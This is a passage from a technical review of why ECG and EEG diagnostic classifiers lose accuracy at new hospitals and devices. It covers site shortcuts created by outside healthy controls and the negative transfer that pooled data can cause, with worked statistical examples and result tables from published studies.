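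The model at first overestimated risk because Ozek and colleagues had deliberately over-represented ill patients in training. Its average predicted risk at the unseen sites was 28.4%, but only 8.7% of patients there had a weak ventricle. They corrected the error with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from the model's scores to the observed outcomes. After they fitted the curve at the training sites, the average prediction at the unseen sites fell to 8.6%. This worked without any labels from the unseen sites because the disease was equally common in both groups. At a hospital where it was rarer, the same curve would again overestimate risk.

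Every patient in the study had an ultrasound scan within 30 days of the ECG, so a doctor had already had a reason to order one. Ozek and colleagues propose using the classifier on routine ECGs to decide who should have a scan. Between 3% and 6% of the general population have a weak ventricle. At a prevalence of 4%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about 15% of positive results would be correct, compared with 29% in the study.

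Specificity also varied by patient group. It was 89.3% in people under 60, 72.3% in those over 75 and 57.0% in people with cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. A hospital with older or sicker patients would therefore have more false alarms at the same threshold, even with identical machines.

Left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, is a harder test. In *Deep learning to predict left ventricular hypertrophy from the electrocardiogram*, Naderi, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate the chamber's mass from the ECG and facts such as age and blood pressure. The correct values came from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). The training data came from UK Biobank, a large study of British volunteers, and the external data from a population study in Pomerania, in north-eastern Germany.

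| | UK Biobank | Pomerania |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 48,835 | 1,423 |
| Mean age | 65 | 52 |
| People with hypertrophy | 1.5% | 5.8% |
| Muscle mass relative to body size | 44 g/m² | 49 g/m² |
| Small muscles inside the chamber | left out of the mass | counted in the mass |
| AUROC for hypertrophy | 0.97 | 0.78 |

Naderi and colleagues got the 0.78 after continuing the network's training on 60% of the Pomeranian participants, so it is not a zero-shot result. They used another 20% to monitor the training and the last 20% to test the network. They don't report a score for the network without this extra training, but it was probably lower. The test group had about 285 people, around 17 of them with hypertrophy, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.69 to 0.88.

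Part of the loss may come from the MRI labels. The Pomeranian method counts the small muscles inside the chamber, which adds to the measured mass, so the same person could have hypertrophy by that method and not by the British one. Labels from MRI avoid differences in how doctors read ECGs but still vary with the measuring protocol.

The home score may also be too high. Earlier networks trained on UK Biobank ECGs reached 0.65 and 0.72, and Naderi and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may have overfitted to that dataset. A second version, which predicted hypertrophy directly, had a home AUROC of 0.88, but both versions scored 0.78 in Pomerania, so the large gap between them at home had disappeared. Without a local score from a network trained only on Pomeranian data, it is unclear how much of the loss comes from patients who are harder to classify.

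### From hospital machines to single-lead devices

Smartwatches, handheld recorders and adhesive patches usually record one lead and are used without a technician. In *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer*, Coppola, Fiorini and colleagues (2026) tested whether hospital models work on such recordings. They trained each of seven published foundation models and their own, RELAY, to recognise the 71 labels of PTB-XL from 12-lead ECGs, then applied the models without retraining to 8,528 recordings from a handheld device and 58,657 ten-second windows from a chest patch.

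Six of the seven published models need twelve channels of input, so the researchers put the recorded lead into one channel and filled the other eleven with zeros. The chest patch's lead matches no standard lead, so they tried every available position and averaged the results. The seventh model, ST-MEM, accepts fewer leads but requires each one to be identified.

RELAY can take ECGs with different sets of leads. It cuts each recorded lead into short segments and builds a graph that links all segments from the same lead and simultaneous segments from different leads. With fewer leads, the graph is smaller. RELAY was pretrained on 9.2 million hospital ECGs, using one to twelve randomly chosen leads from each, and learned to predict the type of hidden segments from the visible ones.

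The table gives AUROC averaged over the rhythm labels that each device's dataset provides.

| Model | Handheld recorder | Chest patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RELAY | 0.876 | 0.815 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.808 | 0.704 |
| ECGFounder | 0.806 | 0.632 |
| MERL | 0.635 | 0.481 |
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.612 | 0.572 |
| ECG-CPC | 0.594 | 0.566 |
| ST-MEM | 0.499 | 0.671 |
| ECGFM-KED | 0.413 | 0.493 |

Accuracy on hospital ECGs predicted these results poorly. ECG-CPC had the highest average AUROC on 12-lead hospital benchmarks (0.897) but was among the weaker models on both devices. RELAY's hospital average was 0.880, in the middle of the group.

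Decision thresholds transferred even less well. Coppola and colleagues chose thresholds that gave 90% specificity for atrial fibrillation on PTB-XL and applied them unchanged to the device recordings. On the handheld recordings, four of the published models flagged almost everyone, and the other three detected at most 11% of the people with fibrillation. RELAY detected 98.7%, but its specificity fell from 90% to 41.4%. If 50 of 1,000 users had fibrillation, RELAY would flag 49 of them and about 557 people without it. Even the best model would need a new threshold, and setting one would require some labelled recordings from the device.

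The missing leads account for much of the loss. Coppola and colleagues also removed leads from ordinary hospital ECGs, leaving the rest of the signal unchanged. The published models lost between 12 and 35 points of AUROC on average, where a point is 0.01. In experiments, versions of RELAY lost 5.6 to 6.4 points when missing leads were filled with zeros instead of omitted, and most of that loss arose when the model was used, not during pretraining. Zeros look like the flat line from a detached electrode, so the model can't tell an absent lead from one with no signal.

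Scores in the 2021 PhysioNet Challenge changed by less than 2% between the 12-lead and 2-lead versions of the test, so these losses don't mean that one or two leads contain too little information. Teams knew which leads they would get and trained classifiers for them. The Challenge scored only diagnoses that doctors make from the ECG itself, and its reduced recordings came from hospital machines, so its results are weak evidence about noisy devices or diseases such as a weak ventricle.

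RELAY's advantage can't be attributed to its design alone, since the eight models differ in size, method and pretraining data. The device datasets have labels only for rhythms and early beats, and no one has yet shown how well these models detect structural heart disease in real device recordings.

### Why some diagnoses transfer better than others

Atrial fibrillation detection often transfers well because the main sign, irregular timing between beats, appears in every lead and remains detectable despite changes in filters, voltage scale and electrode position. The networks in *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) learned to detect fibrillation from the six limb leads of PTB-XL. Without adjustment, they had an AUROC above 0.97 on the CPSC and Chapman datasets and above 0.93 on recordings from portable monitors worn for long periods. Large changes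 in shape, such as the very wide QRS complex of a complete bundle branch block, should also be recognizable despite most differences between machines.

Sex, pumping strength and heart muscle mass have subtler effects on the ECG. A network must combine small differences in voltage and shape, which filters and scaling can alter and which also vary with age and other illnesses. This fits the large accuracy losses for sex and hypertrophy. The classifier for a weak ventricle seems to be an exception, but its test sites belonged to familiar health systems.

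Networks that can't handle their input do badly on rhythm tasks too. When Coppola and colleagues gave the seven published models one randomly chosen hospital lead, the models lost 27.6 points on rhythm tasks and 27.1 on the others. The single lead still showed the timing of the beats, but the models had learned to find it in twelve channels.

A precise definition doesn't guarantee that a classifier will work at a new hospital either. First-degree block is defined as a delay of more than 0.2 seconds from the start of the P wave to the QRS complex. *HeartBeatAI* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.79, 0.60 and 0.00 for detecting it in CPSC with three networks trained on other datasets. The first two results show that the other datasets contained enough information to learn the diagnosis. The third network may have missed the small P wave, or it may have ranked patients well but given them all scores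 below the threshold.

Differences in labeling habits between hospitals can also make the loss of accuracy hard to measure. A model in *Contrastive Learning for Multi Label ECG Classification* (2026) assigns several diagnoses to each ECG, and its overall F1 fell only from 0.503 to 0.484 at a second institution. Its share of wrong yes-or-no decisions fell from 6.8% to 5.4%, perhaps because abnormal labels were rarer there and "no" was more often correct. None of the second institution's recordings were labeled with an enlarged left atrium, but the model flagged about 9% of them for it. Those may all be false alarms, or the staff there may not use that label. The F1 for that diagnosis is zero either way, so a cardiologist would have to reread the flagged ECGs to find out which is true.

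## How healthy controls from another site become a diagnostic shortcut

A classifier trained on patients from one clinic and healthy controls from another site can fail at the clinic that supplied the patients. In the training data, the site perfectly predicts the diagnosis, so any feature that reveals the site, called a site shortcut, also predicts it perfectly.

### How a classifier learns the site

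Suppose researchers combine recordings of 200 dementia patients from clinic A with recordings of 200 healthy volunteers from dataset B. The two sets differ in amplifiers, filters, mains frequency, rooms, dates and instructions. Clinic A may let people doze, while the volunteers in B open and close their eyes on a schedule. In the combined data, these differences separate patients from healthy volunteers, even though they have nothing to do with dementia.

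A simple classifier multiplies each feature x_j by a weight w_j, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability p. With y as the label (1 for ill, 0 for healthy), each training step changes the weight in proportion to a sum over all the training examples:

change in w_j ∝ Σ (y − p) · x_j

At the start of training, p is 0.5 for everyone, so the weight grows fastest for the feature that differs most between the two groups. If that feature identifies the site, p soon comes close to y for every example. Then y − p is almost zero, and the other weights nearly stop changing. The classifier may never learn much about the EEG slowing that dementia causes.

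In an invented example, slowing differs by one standard deviation between ill and healthy people, and a site cue differs by four between clinics A and B. If both are independent and normally distributed, the best score for separating patients from controls in the combined data is slowing + 4 × site cue. Within clinic A, the site cue doesn't separate patients from healthy people, but it still varies from person to person. The classifier multiplies that variation by four, which obscures the difference in slowing and lowers accuracy.

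| | New people from the combined data | Ill and healthy people at clinic A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC, slowing and site cue | 0.998 | 0.57 |
| AUROC, slowing alone | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Ill people flagged, slowing and site cue | 98% | 98% |
| Healthy people flagged, slowing and site cue | 2% | 97% |

The 0.998 comes from cross-validation on the combined data. Holding out whole patients doesn't change this, because every held-out patient still comes from clinic A and every held-out control from B. Leaving out a whole site doesn't help either, because without clinic A there are no patients to train on. Developers who compare models by their cross-validated scores will also tend to choose the one that recognises the site best.

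### Temple patients and Leipzig volunteers

About half of the EEGs from people with seizures look normal to an expert. Wagh and Varatharajah (2020), in *EEG-GCNN*, tried to find signs of neurological disease in normal-looking EEGs. Their 1,385 patients came from the Temple collection in Philadelphia and had EEGs that experts had read as normal. Their 208 controls were healthy volunteers from a research study in Leipzig, Germany.

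They reduced each recording to eight bipolar channels and measured the strength of six frequency bands in ten-second windows. The network treats the channels as points in a graph, with links that depend on their distance on the scalp and their coherence, a measure of how closely two signals follow each other. On 421 patients and 57 volunteers held out from training, the network had an AUROC of 0.90 and a balanced accuracy of up to 0.85. A random forest had an AUROC of 0.80, and an ordinary neural network 0.71.

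These scores cannot establish that the network detects disease, because Wagh and Varatharajah labelled every Temple recording as diseased and every Leipzig recording as healthy. A program that only identified the dataset would score 1.0. Zare found that such programs are easy to build, using dataset-identity probes on other EEG collections. *Harmonizing and aligning M/EEG datasets with covariance-based techniques* instead labelled normal Temple recordings as healthy.

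Several differences between the datasets could have helped the network tell them apart. Wagh and Varatharajah filtered 50 Hz interference out of both, but Temple's recordings come from Philadelphia, where the mains frequency is 60 Hz. The 60 Hz hum would not appear in their frequency bands, which stopped at 40 Hz. But it reaches all the electrodes at once, so it would raise the coherence between Temple's channels if the calculation included 60 Hz. The Leipzig volunteers were also either 20 to 35 or 59 to 77 years old, so every middle-aged person in the study was labelled a patient.

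The network did slightly better with only a tenth of the training data, reaching an AUROC of 0.92. Wagh and Varatharajah found this counter-intuitive. A large, consistent difference between the two recording systems could explain it, because such a difference would be easy to learn from little data, but the result doesn't prove that the network relied on one. They acknowledge the different systems as a possible confounder and call for studies that record patients and controls on the same equipment. A simpler first test would be to run the trained network on healthy people recorded at Temple and count how many it flags.

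### The same design in ECG

*CNN and SVM-Based Models for the Detection of Heart Failure* (Botros, Mourad-Chehade and Laplanche, 2022) used ECGs from 18 healthy people in one public database and 15 people with heart failure in another. Its networks classified two-second ECG segments with over 99% accuracy in tests only on people whose recordings were not used in training.

The healthy recordings were sampled at 128 Hz and the heart failure recordings at 250 Hz. Botros and colleagues upsampled the healthy recordings to 250 Hz, which left an empty band between 64 and 125 Hz that a network could use to separate the groups. Age was another cue, particularly among women, since the healthy women were 20 to 50 and those with heart failure were 54 to 63. Filtering both groups to below 40 Hz before repeating the test would remove the frequency cue but not the age difference.

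A shortcut can also arise when only part of the training data has this problem. *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG* (Reyna, Koscova and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to find people with Chagas disease, a parasitic infection common in Latin America that can damage the heart. The organisers supplied three sources of training data.

| Source | Recordings | With Chagas disease | Basis of the label | Samples a second |
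| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CODE (15% subset), Brazil | 335,621 | 1.92% | Patients' own reports | 400 |
| SaMi-Trop, Brazil | 1,631 | 100% | Blood tests | 400 |
| PTB-XL, Germany | 21,779 | 0% | Assumed, because the disease is not endemic in Europe | 500 |

Each program was scored by the fraction of all infected people who appeared in the 5% of recordings it ranked highest, so a random ranking would score 0.05. A program that recognised only the source of each recording, and ranked SaMi-Trop first, CODE next in random order and PTB-XL last, would score 0.24 on the training data without detecting any sign of disease. Its top 5% would include all 1,631 SaMi-Trop recordings and about 313 other infected people, out of roughly 8,075 infected people in total.

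This shortcut didn't help on the hidden test data, because each hidden source included both infected and uninfected Brazilians. The median team scored 0.279 on the validation recordings, 0.275 on new recordings from the same source, and 0.236 and 0.100 on two other sources. Reyna and colleagues attribute the losses to different machines and, for the lowest score, to people with fewer symptoms. The contest results don't show how much of the loss came from shortcuts. One team left PTB-XL out of training, according to *A ResNet with CBAM Attention Module Ensemble to Detect Chagas Disease*. That removes the German shortcut, but the source-only program would still score 0.24 on the remaining data because of SaMi-Trop.

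### London patients and Montreal controls

Careful matching doesn't solve the problem. In *Disordered descent into sleep*, Biabani, Birdseye and colleagues (2026) studied how people fall asleep. All 48 patients came from a sleep clinic in London, and all 48 controls came from a public archive in Montreal because the clinic had too few healthy people with suitable recordings. The study compared groups without training a classifier, but it has the same design.

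Researchers often deal with site differences by adding the site to a regression:

measurement = a + b · (ill) + c · (London) + noise

In the study by Biabani and colleagues, every patient was in London and every healthy control was in Montreal, so the data determine only the sum of the disease effect and the site effect. They state that they could not include site as a separate variable. If patients score 10 points above controls, the disease might account for all 10 points or for only 2. Adding more patients from London and more controls from Montreal would not separate the two effects.

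They matched the controls to the patients by sex and age. The average ages were close, at 42.8 for patients and 44.4 for controls, but paired patients and controls differed by 11.2 years on average. They also used only channels that both sites had recorded, and applied the same reference and filters to both sites' recordings.

The eight fibromyalgia patients took much longer to pass through the stages than their controls (a score of 9.5 against 0.0, p ≈ 0.015). The twelve patients with narcolepsy passed through the stages out of order more often than their controls (p ≈ 0.036). Biabani and colleagues then compared the patient groups with one another, which keeps the site constant. The fibromyalgia patients were still slower, and the narcolepsy patients were faster than the other groups combined (p = 0.037).

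The comparison within London is good evidence that the diseases differ from one another, but it cannot show how any of them differs from healthy sleep. The two groups of patients with other sleep disorders provide some indirect evidence of this, since their timing was close to that of the Montreal controls. If the London clinic had a large effect on timing, it should have shifted theirs too, unless their diseases happened to cancel it. Biabani and colleagues conclude that they cannot rule out remaining site effects.

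### Two kinds of recorder in one hospital

Healthy controls may be recorded on different equipment from patients even at the same hospital. *Patient-wise evaluation of sleep-disorder classifiers on the CAP Sleep Database* (Ifat, Mridul and Bhuiyan, 2026) analysed recordings of 94 people from a sleep centre in Parma, Italy. Of the 79 patients, 77 had been recorded on the centre's main system, but nine of the 15 healthy controls had been recorded on other systems, with different sampling rates, filters and voltage ranges.

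Ifat and colleagues tested whether a classifier could identify the recorder from healthy controls alone, so disease could not help it. The AUROC was 1.000 on the original features. It was still 0.852 after they matched the sampling rates, filters and scales, although with 15 people the lower confidence limit was 0.589. Two stricter methods of matching made the recorder easier to identify, with AUROCs of 0.963 and 0.926.

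The best classifier labelled people as healthy or as having one of four sleep disorders, with a balanced accuracy of 0.572, where chance is 0.20. It correctly identified healthy people 34 percentage points more often when they were recorded on other systems than on the main one. Among people recorded on the main system, balanced accuracy fell to 0.530. Age alone gave 0.504, so most of the classifier's apparent performance could come from age and equipment.

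Comparing patients with insomnia to patients with periodic leg movements avoided both problems, because the two groups had the same median age, 58, and the same recorder. The features separated them with an AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.582 for age. That suggests a real signal, but there were only 19 patients.

### Seven depression sites with similar equipment

Wong and colleagues designed their depression dataset to avoid these problems. Most recordings came from the same model of wireless 32-channel recorder, and one team assessed the people at sites 3 to 6. But the sites recruited very different mixes of people.

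| Site | Healthy controls | People with depression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 148 | 0 |
| 1 | 40 | 92 |
| 2 | 186 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 70 |
| 4 | 3 | 216 |
| 5 | 32 | 28 |
| 6 | 0 | 10 |

A rule could ignore the EEG and label everyone at sites 0 and 2 healthy and everyone at sites 3, 4 and 6 depressed. It would be right for 148 + 186 + 70 + 216 + 10 = 630 of the 635 people at those sites, or 99.2%.

Only sites 1 and 5 have many patients and many controls. Site 1 recorded its patients in one concentrated period and its controls in another, which is a common practice. Any change between the two periods, such as a new technician or worn electrodes, would predict the diagnosis even within that site. Site 5 interleaved patients and controls throughout, so such changes affected both groups alike. Wong and colleagues deliberately kept site 1 to see the effect of recruiting in batches.

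Their method, CRCC, receives the strength of the EEG rhythms at each electrode in ten-second pieces. A network first learns to reconstruct hidden parts of this input from public EEG datasets. It then learns to diagnose depression, with two extra penalties that discourage it from using the site:

- A contrastive penalty pulls together the network's representations of people with the same diagnosis at different sites, and pushes apart those of people with different diagnoses at the same site.
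- A site-adversarial penalty uses two additional classifiers, one for patients and one for controls, that try to identify the site from the network's representation. Training changes the network so that they fail.

Wong and colleagues held out site 1 or site 5 and trained on the other six. They chose the model version that did best on validation participants from the training sites, then applied it to the held-out site without adjustment. They compared CRCC with a small network given the same inputs and with two foundation models, LaBraM and EEGPT. The table gives balanced accuracy, and its validation column is the average over the four tests.

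| Model | Validation | Site 1, eyes open | Site 1, eyes closed | Site 5, eyes open | Site 5, eyes closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small network | 0.776 | 0.570 | 0.537 | 0.526 | 0.493 |
| LaBraM | 0.792 | 0.504 | 0.541 | 0.496 | 0.465 |
| EEGPT | 0.764 | 0.491 | 0.470 | 0.472 | 0.500 |
| CRCC | 0.824 | 0.645 | 0.659 | 0.563 | 0.671 |

The best earlier models scored nearly as well as CRCC in validation but barely better than chance at new sites. The paper reports that they averaged 0.800 in validation and 0.527 at the new sites, against 0.824 and 0.634 for CRCC. Picking the best earlier model in each new-site column gives an average of 0.534, which reduces CRCC's gain from the reported 10.7 points to about 10.

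The validation scores are not evidence that any of the models detect depression. If the site-only rule also predicted the larger group at the sixth training site, its balanced accuracy would be about 0.95 with site 1 held out and 0.94 with site 5 held out. The scores at the new sites are more informative but imprecise. Sampling error alone gives a 95% margin of about ±0.09 at site 1 and ±0.12 at site 5, so CRCC's 0.563 at site 5 is compatible with chance. The paper doesn't give the AUROC at the new sites, so it is unclear whether a better threshold would help.

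Wong and colleagues argue that batch recruitment inflated the small network's result at site 1, because the patients there lay far from the rest of the data in the network's representation. The small network did score 0.044 higher at site 1 than at site 5, both with eyes open and with eyes closed, but this difference is well within the margin of error. The patients at site 1 also had the most severe symptoms, which could make them easier to recognise.

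### What CRCC's components contribute

Wong and colleagues removed parts of CRCC in turn and repeated the test with site 1 held out and eyes open.

| Version | Validation | Site 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full CRCC | 0.832 | 0.645 |
| No pretraining | 0.545 | 0.471 |
| No contrastive penalty | 0.646 | 0.530 |
| Contrastive penalty that ignores sites | 0.847 | 0.604 |
| No site-adversarial penalty | 0.728 | 0.529 |

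Choosing the contrastive pairs by site lowered the validation score by 0.015 and raised the new-site score by 0.041. Removing a site shortcut should have this effect, although the 0.041 gain could be chance. The other rows are harder to interpret. Without pretraining, the network could hardly classify people from its own training sites, so that comparison mainly shows that a large network needs training data from more than a few hundred people. The small network, at 0.570, also scored higher than three of the four reduced versions.

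The data limit both penalties. The contrastive penalty needs ill and healthy people from the same site. With site 1 held out, only sites 3, 4 and 5 have both, and sites 3 and 4 have just five healthy people between them. In the same training set, 334 of the 371 controls come from sites 0 and 2, and 296 of the 324 patients come from sites 3, 4 and 6. A feature that distinguishes these two groups of sites is the most valuable shortcut, but it would hardly help a site classifier that compares controls only with controls, or patients only with patients. The site-adversarial penalty therefore does little to discourage the network from using it.

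With site 1 held out and eyes open, the site classifiers still identified the correct site for 64% of controls, compared with 50% for always guessing the largest site. For patients, both figures were 67%. Wong and colleagues report that suppressing site information improves performance at new sites. As evidence, they compare the model version that did best in validation with the one that did best at the new site, but the site classifiers' accuracy differed by at most 0.011 between the two.

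That comparison does show that the validation score is a poor guide to performance at the new site. The versions that did best there averaged 0.78 at that site but only 0.67 in validation. The 0.78 is too high, because these versions were picked from many by their scores on the test people. Still, a developer who selected by validation score would have rejected them.

Adding training sites appeared to help, as balanced accuracy at site 1 rose each time Wong and colleagues increased the number, from two up to six, and reached 0.698. But each added site also brought more people, and site 5 brought the only large set of patients and controls recorded at the same site. To isolate the benefit of site variety, they would need to hold the number of people and the mix of diagnoses constant while adding sites.

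Two further analyses provide weak evidence that CRCC detects depression. The controls it misclassified had higher symptom scores than other controls, and the patients it missed had milder symptoms. But average severity also differs between sites, so a classifier that recognised sites could produce some of this pattern. Wong and colleagues also compared the inputs CRCC relied on in the training data with those it relied on at the new site. In eyes-closed recordings, the correlation between the two was 0.81 for site 1 but only 0.27 for site 5, where recruitment was better controlled.

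### Checks that reveal a shortcut

The simplest check is to tabulate the diagnosis against site, machine and recording date, and calculate how accurately a rule can predict the diagnosis from those alone, without the EEG or ECG. If a classifier scores below this rule, as the models did in the depression study, its accuracy is not evidence that it detects anything else. A rule that uses only age and sex is a similar baseline.

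Ifat and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell healthy people from two sources apart. This kind of test can show that recordings contain a cue to their source, but not that the diagnostic classifier uses it. To check that, researchers can run the finished classifier on healthy people recorded at the patients' clinic, or on patients recorded with the controls' equipment. If it labels most of the healthy people from the clinic as patients, it has probably learned to recognize the site.

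Using the same device at both sites does not rule out a shortcut. Two clinics with the same amplifier can still differ in skin preparation, electrical interference, staff and the state of the people they record. Wong and colleagues found that recordings clustered by site in the small network's representation, even though most came from one model of recorder. Matching ages removes only one cue, and researchers cannot match people on things nobody recorded, such as how much they slept the night before.

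The most direct test for this shortcut uses ill and healthy people from one clinic, recorded in the same period on the same machines, and excludes anyone whose data was used to train or choose the model. Site 5 comes close to this design, but its 60 people give a margin of error of ±0.12. Halving that margin would take about 240 people.

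## When external healthy recordings help and when they hurt

The site shortcut is strongest when every healthy person comes from outside the clinic, as in EEG-GCNN. Many clinics have at least a few controls of their own and can use outside recordings with less risk. Whether the outside recordings help then depends on how much local data the clinic has, how much the outside recordings differ from the local ones, and whether the outside source also includes patients.

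### Negative transfer

Negative transfer occurs when adding source data makes a model worse at the target than target data alone. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, measure it as a gap between two errors:

negative transfer gap = R(A(S,T)) − R(A(∅,T))

S is the outside data, T is the clinic's own data and A is a training method. R is the resulting classifier's expected error on new people at the clinic. The second term is the error when the same method is trained only on local data. If a network's error is 30% with local data alone and 34% with outside data added, the gap is 4 percentage points and the outside data made the classifier worse.

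A comparison of pooled and local training data must use the same method for both. If researchers compared a network trained on pooled data with a random forest trained locally, the difference might come from the algorithm rather than the data. *Learning aligned EEG representations with subject-specific encoders* (Lopes, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026) applies the same condition to decoding imagined movements, where each person counts as a separate domain.

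The effect of outside data also depends on the amount of local data. A clinic with no labelled recordings has a baseline no better than guessing, so outside data can hardly lower its accuracy. With plenty of local data the baseline is strong, and even outside data that differs only slightly can lower accuracy. More local data makes it easier to identify the useful parts of the outside data during training.

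*A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) lists four causes: a large difference between source and target, a training method without safeguards, poor source data, and noisy or changing target data. It also notes that nobody can calculate how much the source data helps or hurts without labelled target data. Clinics that are short of controls therefore have the most trouble checking whether outside controls help. With 40 patients and 10 controls, an AUROC of 0.75 has a 95% margin of about ±0.15, even if cross-validation tests on every person once, so a clinic could not detect a loss of 0.05 from outside data.

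### Four uses of outside data

| Use | Local data | Outside data | Can the site predict the diagnosis in training? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only controls | Patients | Healthy people | Perfectly |
| Extra controls | Patients and a few controls | Healthy people | Partly |
| Normative reference | Patients, sometimes controls | Healthy people, who define the normal range | Not while researchers fit the normal range |
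| Mixed sources | Patients and controls | Patients and controls | Only as far as prevalence differs |

The formal definition cannot be applied when outside recordings are the only controls, because the clinic has no healthy people to train a local baseline on. Researchers can then only compare the classifier with chance or with a simple rule based on age, and even those comparisons require healthy people from the clinic for testing.

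### Forty patients, ten local controls and thirty outside controls

Suppose a clinic has recordings of 40 patients and 10 healthy people, and adds 30 healthy people from a public dataset. This balances the classes at 40 people each, but 80% of the local recordings come from patients and all the outside ones come from healthy people. A rule that ignores disease and calls every local recording ill and every outside recording healthy is right for 70 of the 80 people. At the clinic, the same rule calls everyone ill, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

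Training on the 50 local people alone also favours the ill class, since four in five are patients. Developers usually notice that imbalance and give the controls more weight. Adding 30 outside controls makes the classes equal, so developers may think no correction is necessary.

The table shows the size of the effect in the invented example from the previous section, where the site cue is four times as strong as the slowing. The results are for a linear classifier fitted to a very large sample with the stated proportions. In the last row, the classifier uses only slowing and gives equal weight to ill and healthy people.

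| Controls in training | AUROC on the pooled data | AUROC at the clinic | Ill people flagged at the clinic | Healthy people flagged at the clinic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 outside | 0.998 | 0.57 | 98% | 97% |
| 10 local and 30 outside | 0.92 | 0.67 | 93% | 80% |
| The same, with each local control counted four times | 0.91 | 0.74 | 63% | 28% |
| Slowing alone | – | 0.76 | 69% | 31% |

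Ten local controls improve the ranking at the clinic, but the classifier still flags 80% of healthy people there. Counting each local control four times balances the local data and removes most of the damage. Some remains because the outside source has no patients, so the site still predicts the diagnosis among the outside recordings. No choice of weights can fix that while keeping the outside controls.

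The pooled AUROC is nearly the same in the second and third rows, but the share of healthy people flagged at the clinic falls from 80% to 28%. A developer who looked only at the pooled AUROC would slightly prefer the worse classifier, the one in the second row.

### How small a site difference cancels the benefit

Because the table assumes very large samples, it leaves out the reason for adding controls, which is that ten people give a poor estimate of what is normal. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 among healthy people, and the outside site shifts its average by b. With n local and m outside controls, the expected squared error in the estimated healthy average at the clinic is:

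local controls only: 1/n

all controls pooled: 1/(n + m) + (m·b/(n + m))²

Pooling local and outside controls reduces random error but adds bias. The pooled and local-only estimates have the same mean squared error when b² = 1/n + 1/m, where b is the shift between sites in standard deviations, n is the number of local controls and m is the number of outside controls. With 10 local and 30 outside controls, this happens at b = 0.37. If the shift is larger, the clinic gets a better estimate from its own 10 controls alone.

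Adding more outside controls does not raise this limit. With 10 local controls and 3,000 outside ones, the break-even shift falls to 0.32. With 100 local and 300 outside controls, it is only 0.12. This fits the observation by Wang and colleagues that a target with plenty of data is easier to harm.

A shift of 0.37 is small. A classifier using only this feature to tell healthy people at the two sites apart would have an AUROC of 0.60. Zare's probes identified the dataset with an AUROC of 1.000, but they combined many features, some of which may differ much less on their own.

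A clinic with 10 local and 30 outside controls can measure the shift before using the outside recordings, but the standard error is √(1/10 + 1/30) ≈ 0.37, the same as the break-even shift. The clinic would need to measure a shift about twice the break-even value before it could be confident that the shift was real.

Wang and colleagues propose a way to discard harmful source data automatically. They weight each outside example by P_T(x,y)/P_S(x,y), which is how much more common that combination of recording and diagnosis is at the target than at the source. A second network estimates the weight by learning to tell source examples from target examples. In tests on image datasets, the weighting improved all six training methods they added it to. If a clinic's outside controls are easy to recognise, their weights would be close to zero. The method would then ignore those controls, which would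 prevent harm but also remove their benefit.

### Cases in which more data did harm

The best-documented cases of harm do not involve EEG or ECG diagnosis. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied chest X-rays from four public datasets, treating each as a hospital. For each condition, they trained one version of a network on images from one hospital and another on images from two, then tested both versions on new images from both hospitals. The 12 ordered pairs of hospitals and nine labels gave 108 comparisons.

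The measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among four groups of test images (ill and healthy people at each hospital). Adding training images from the second hospital lowered it in 47 of the 108 cases (43%), even though the test included that hospital. With the total number of training images held fixed, it fell in 51% of cases.

Compton and colleagues attribute the harm to differences in prevalence. Pneumonia, for example, appears in 6.8% of one dataset and 1.3% of another. A network trained on both can gain accuracy overall by recognising the hospital and predicting pneumonia more often where prevalence is higher. This helps it classify ill people at the high-prevalence hospital and healthy people at the other, but makes it less accurate for everyone else. They found this pattern in 37 of the 47 harmful cases. Another network could tell two pairs of hospitals apart almost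 perfectly from an 8-by-8-pixel patch at the centre of the image.

For most conditions, the harm grew as the prevalence in the added dataset fell relative to the original one. A healthy-only dataset is the extreme case, with a prevalence of zero, and the usual remedy of balancing prevalence between hospitals fails for it. Compton and colleagues removed healthy images from the lower-prevalence dataset until both had the same share of ill people. This improved 45 of the 47 harmful cases, and 33 of those 45 then did better than training on one hospital. With a healthy-only dataset, the same procedure would remove every recording, because the share of patients stays at zero however many healthy people are kept.

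However, balancing made the result worse in 26 of the 61 cases in which data from the second hospital had helped, probably because it discarded some of the data.

Misplaced thresholds may explain part of the harm. The median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was 0.16, so the networks misclassified most people in that group. Adding many healthy images lowers a network's outputs, so at an unchanged threshold it can miss more ill people even if it doesn't use the hospital as a cue. An earlier X-ray study that Compton and colleagues cite found higher average accuracy and AUROC after pooling two sources, but an average can rise while performance falls in one group.

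Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, address a single clinic's question more directly because they tested only on the original hospital. They predicted death in intensive care from patient records at 12 American hospitals, using 1,500 training patients and 400 test patients from each. With logistic regression, adding hospital 443's records raised the AUROC by 0.08 at one hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at another.

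Shen and colleagues then tried to predict which hospitals would help. They trained a classifier to tell two hospitals apart and used its average score as a distance, much like the proxy A-distance. Larger distances went with larger losses when a model moved between hospitals, but the correlation was only −0.30. Differences in age, sex, race and death rates did not significantly predict the loss.

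For one hospital with an AUROC of 0.842 on its own data, adding data from the three closest hospitals raised it to 0.855, and adding data from the three most distant lowered it to 0.826. (The text calls both sets the "worst three", but the discussion shows that 0.855 belongs to the closest.) Death rates were mostly 5 to 10%, so 400 test patients include perhaps 20 to 40 deaths, and differences this small could be due to chance. The result also depended on the model, since with a neural network even the three most distant hospitals slightly helped hospital 443.

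Every hospital in these two studies contributed both ill and healthy people, or both patients who died and patients who survived. The harm therefore arose under better conditions than a clinic has when its outside data come only from healthy people.

### Data from people without ALS

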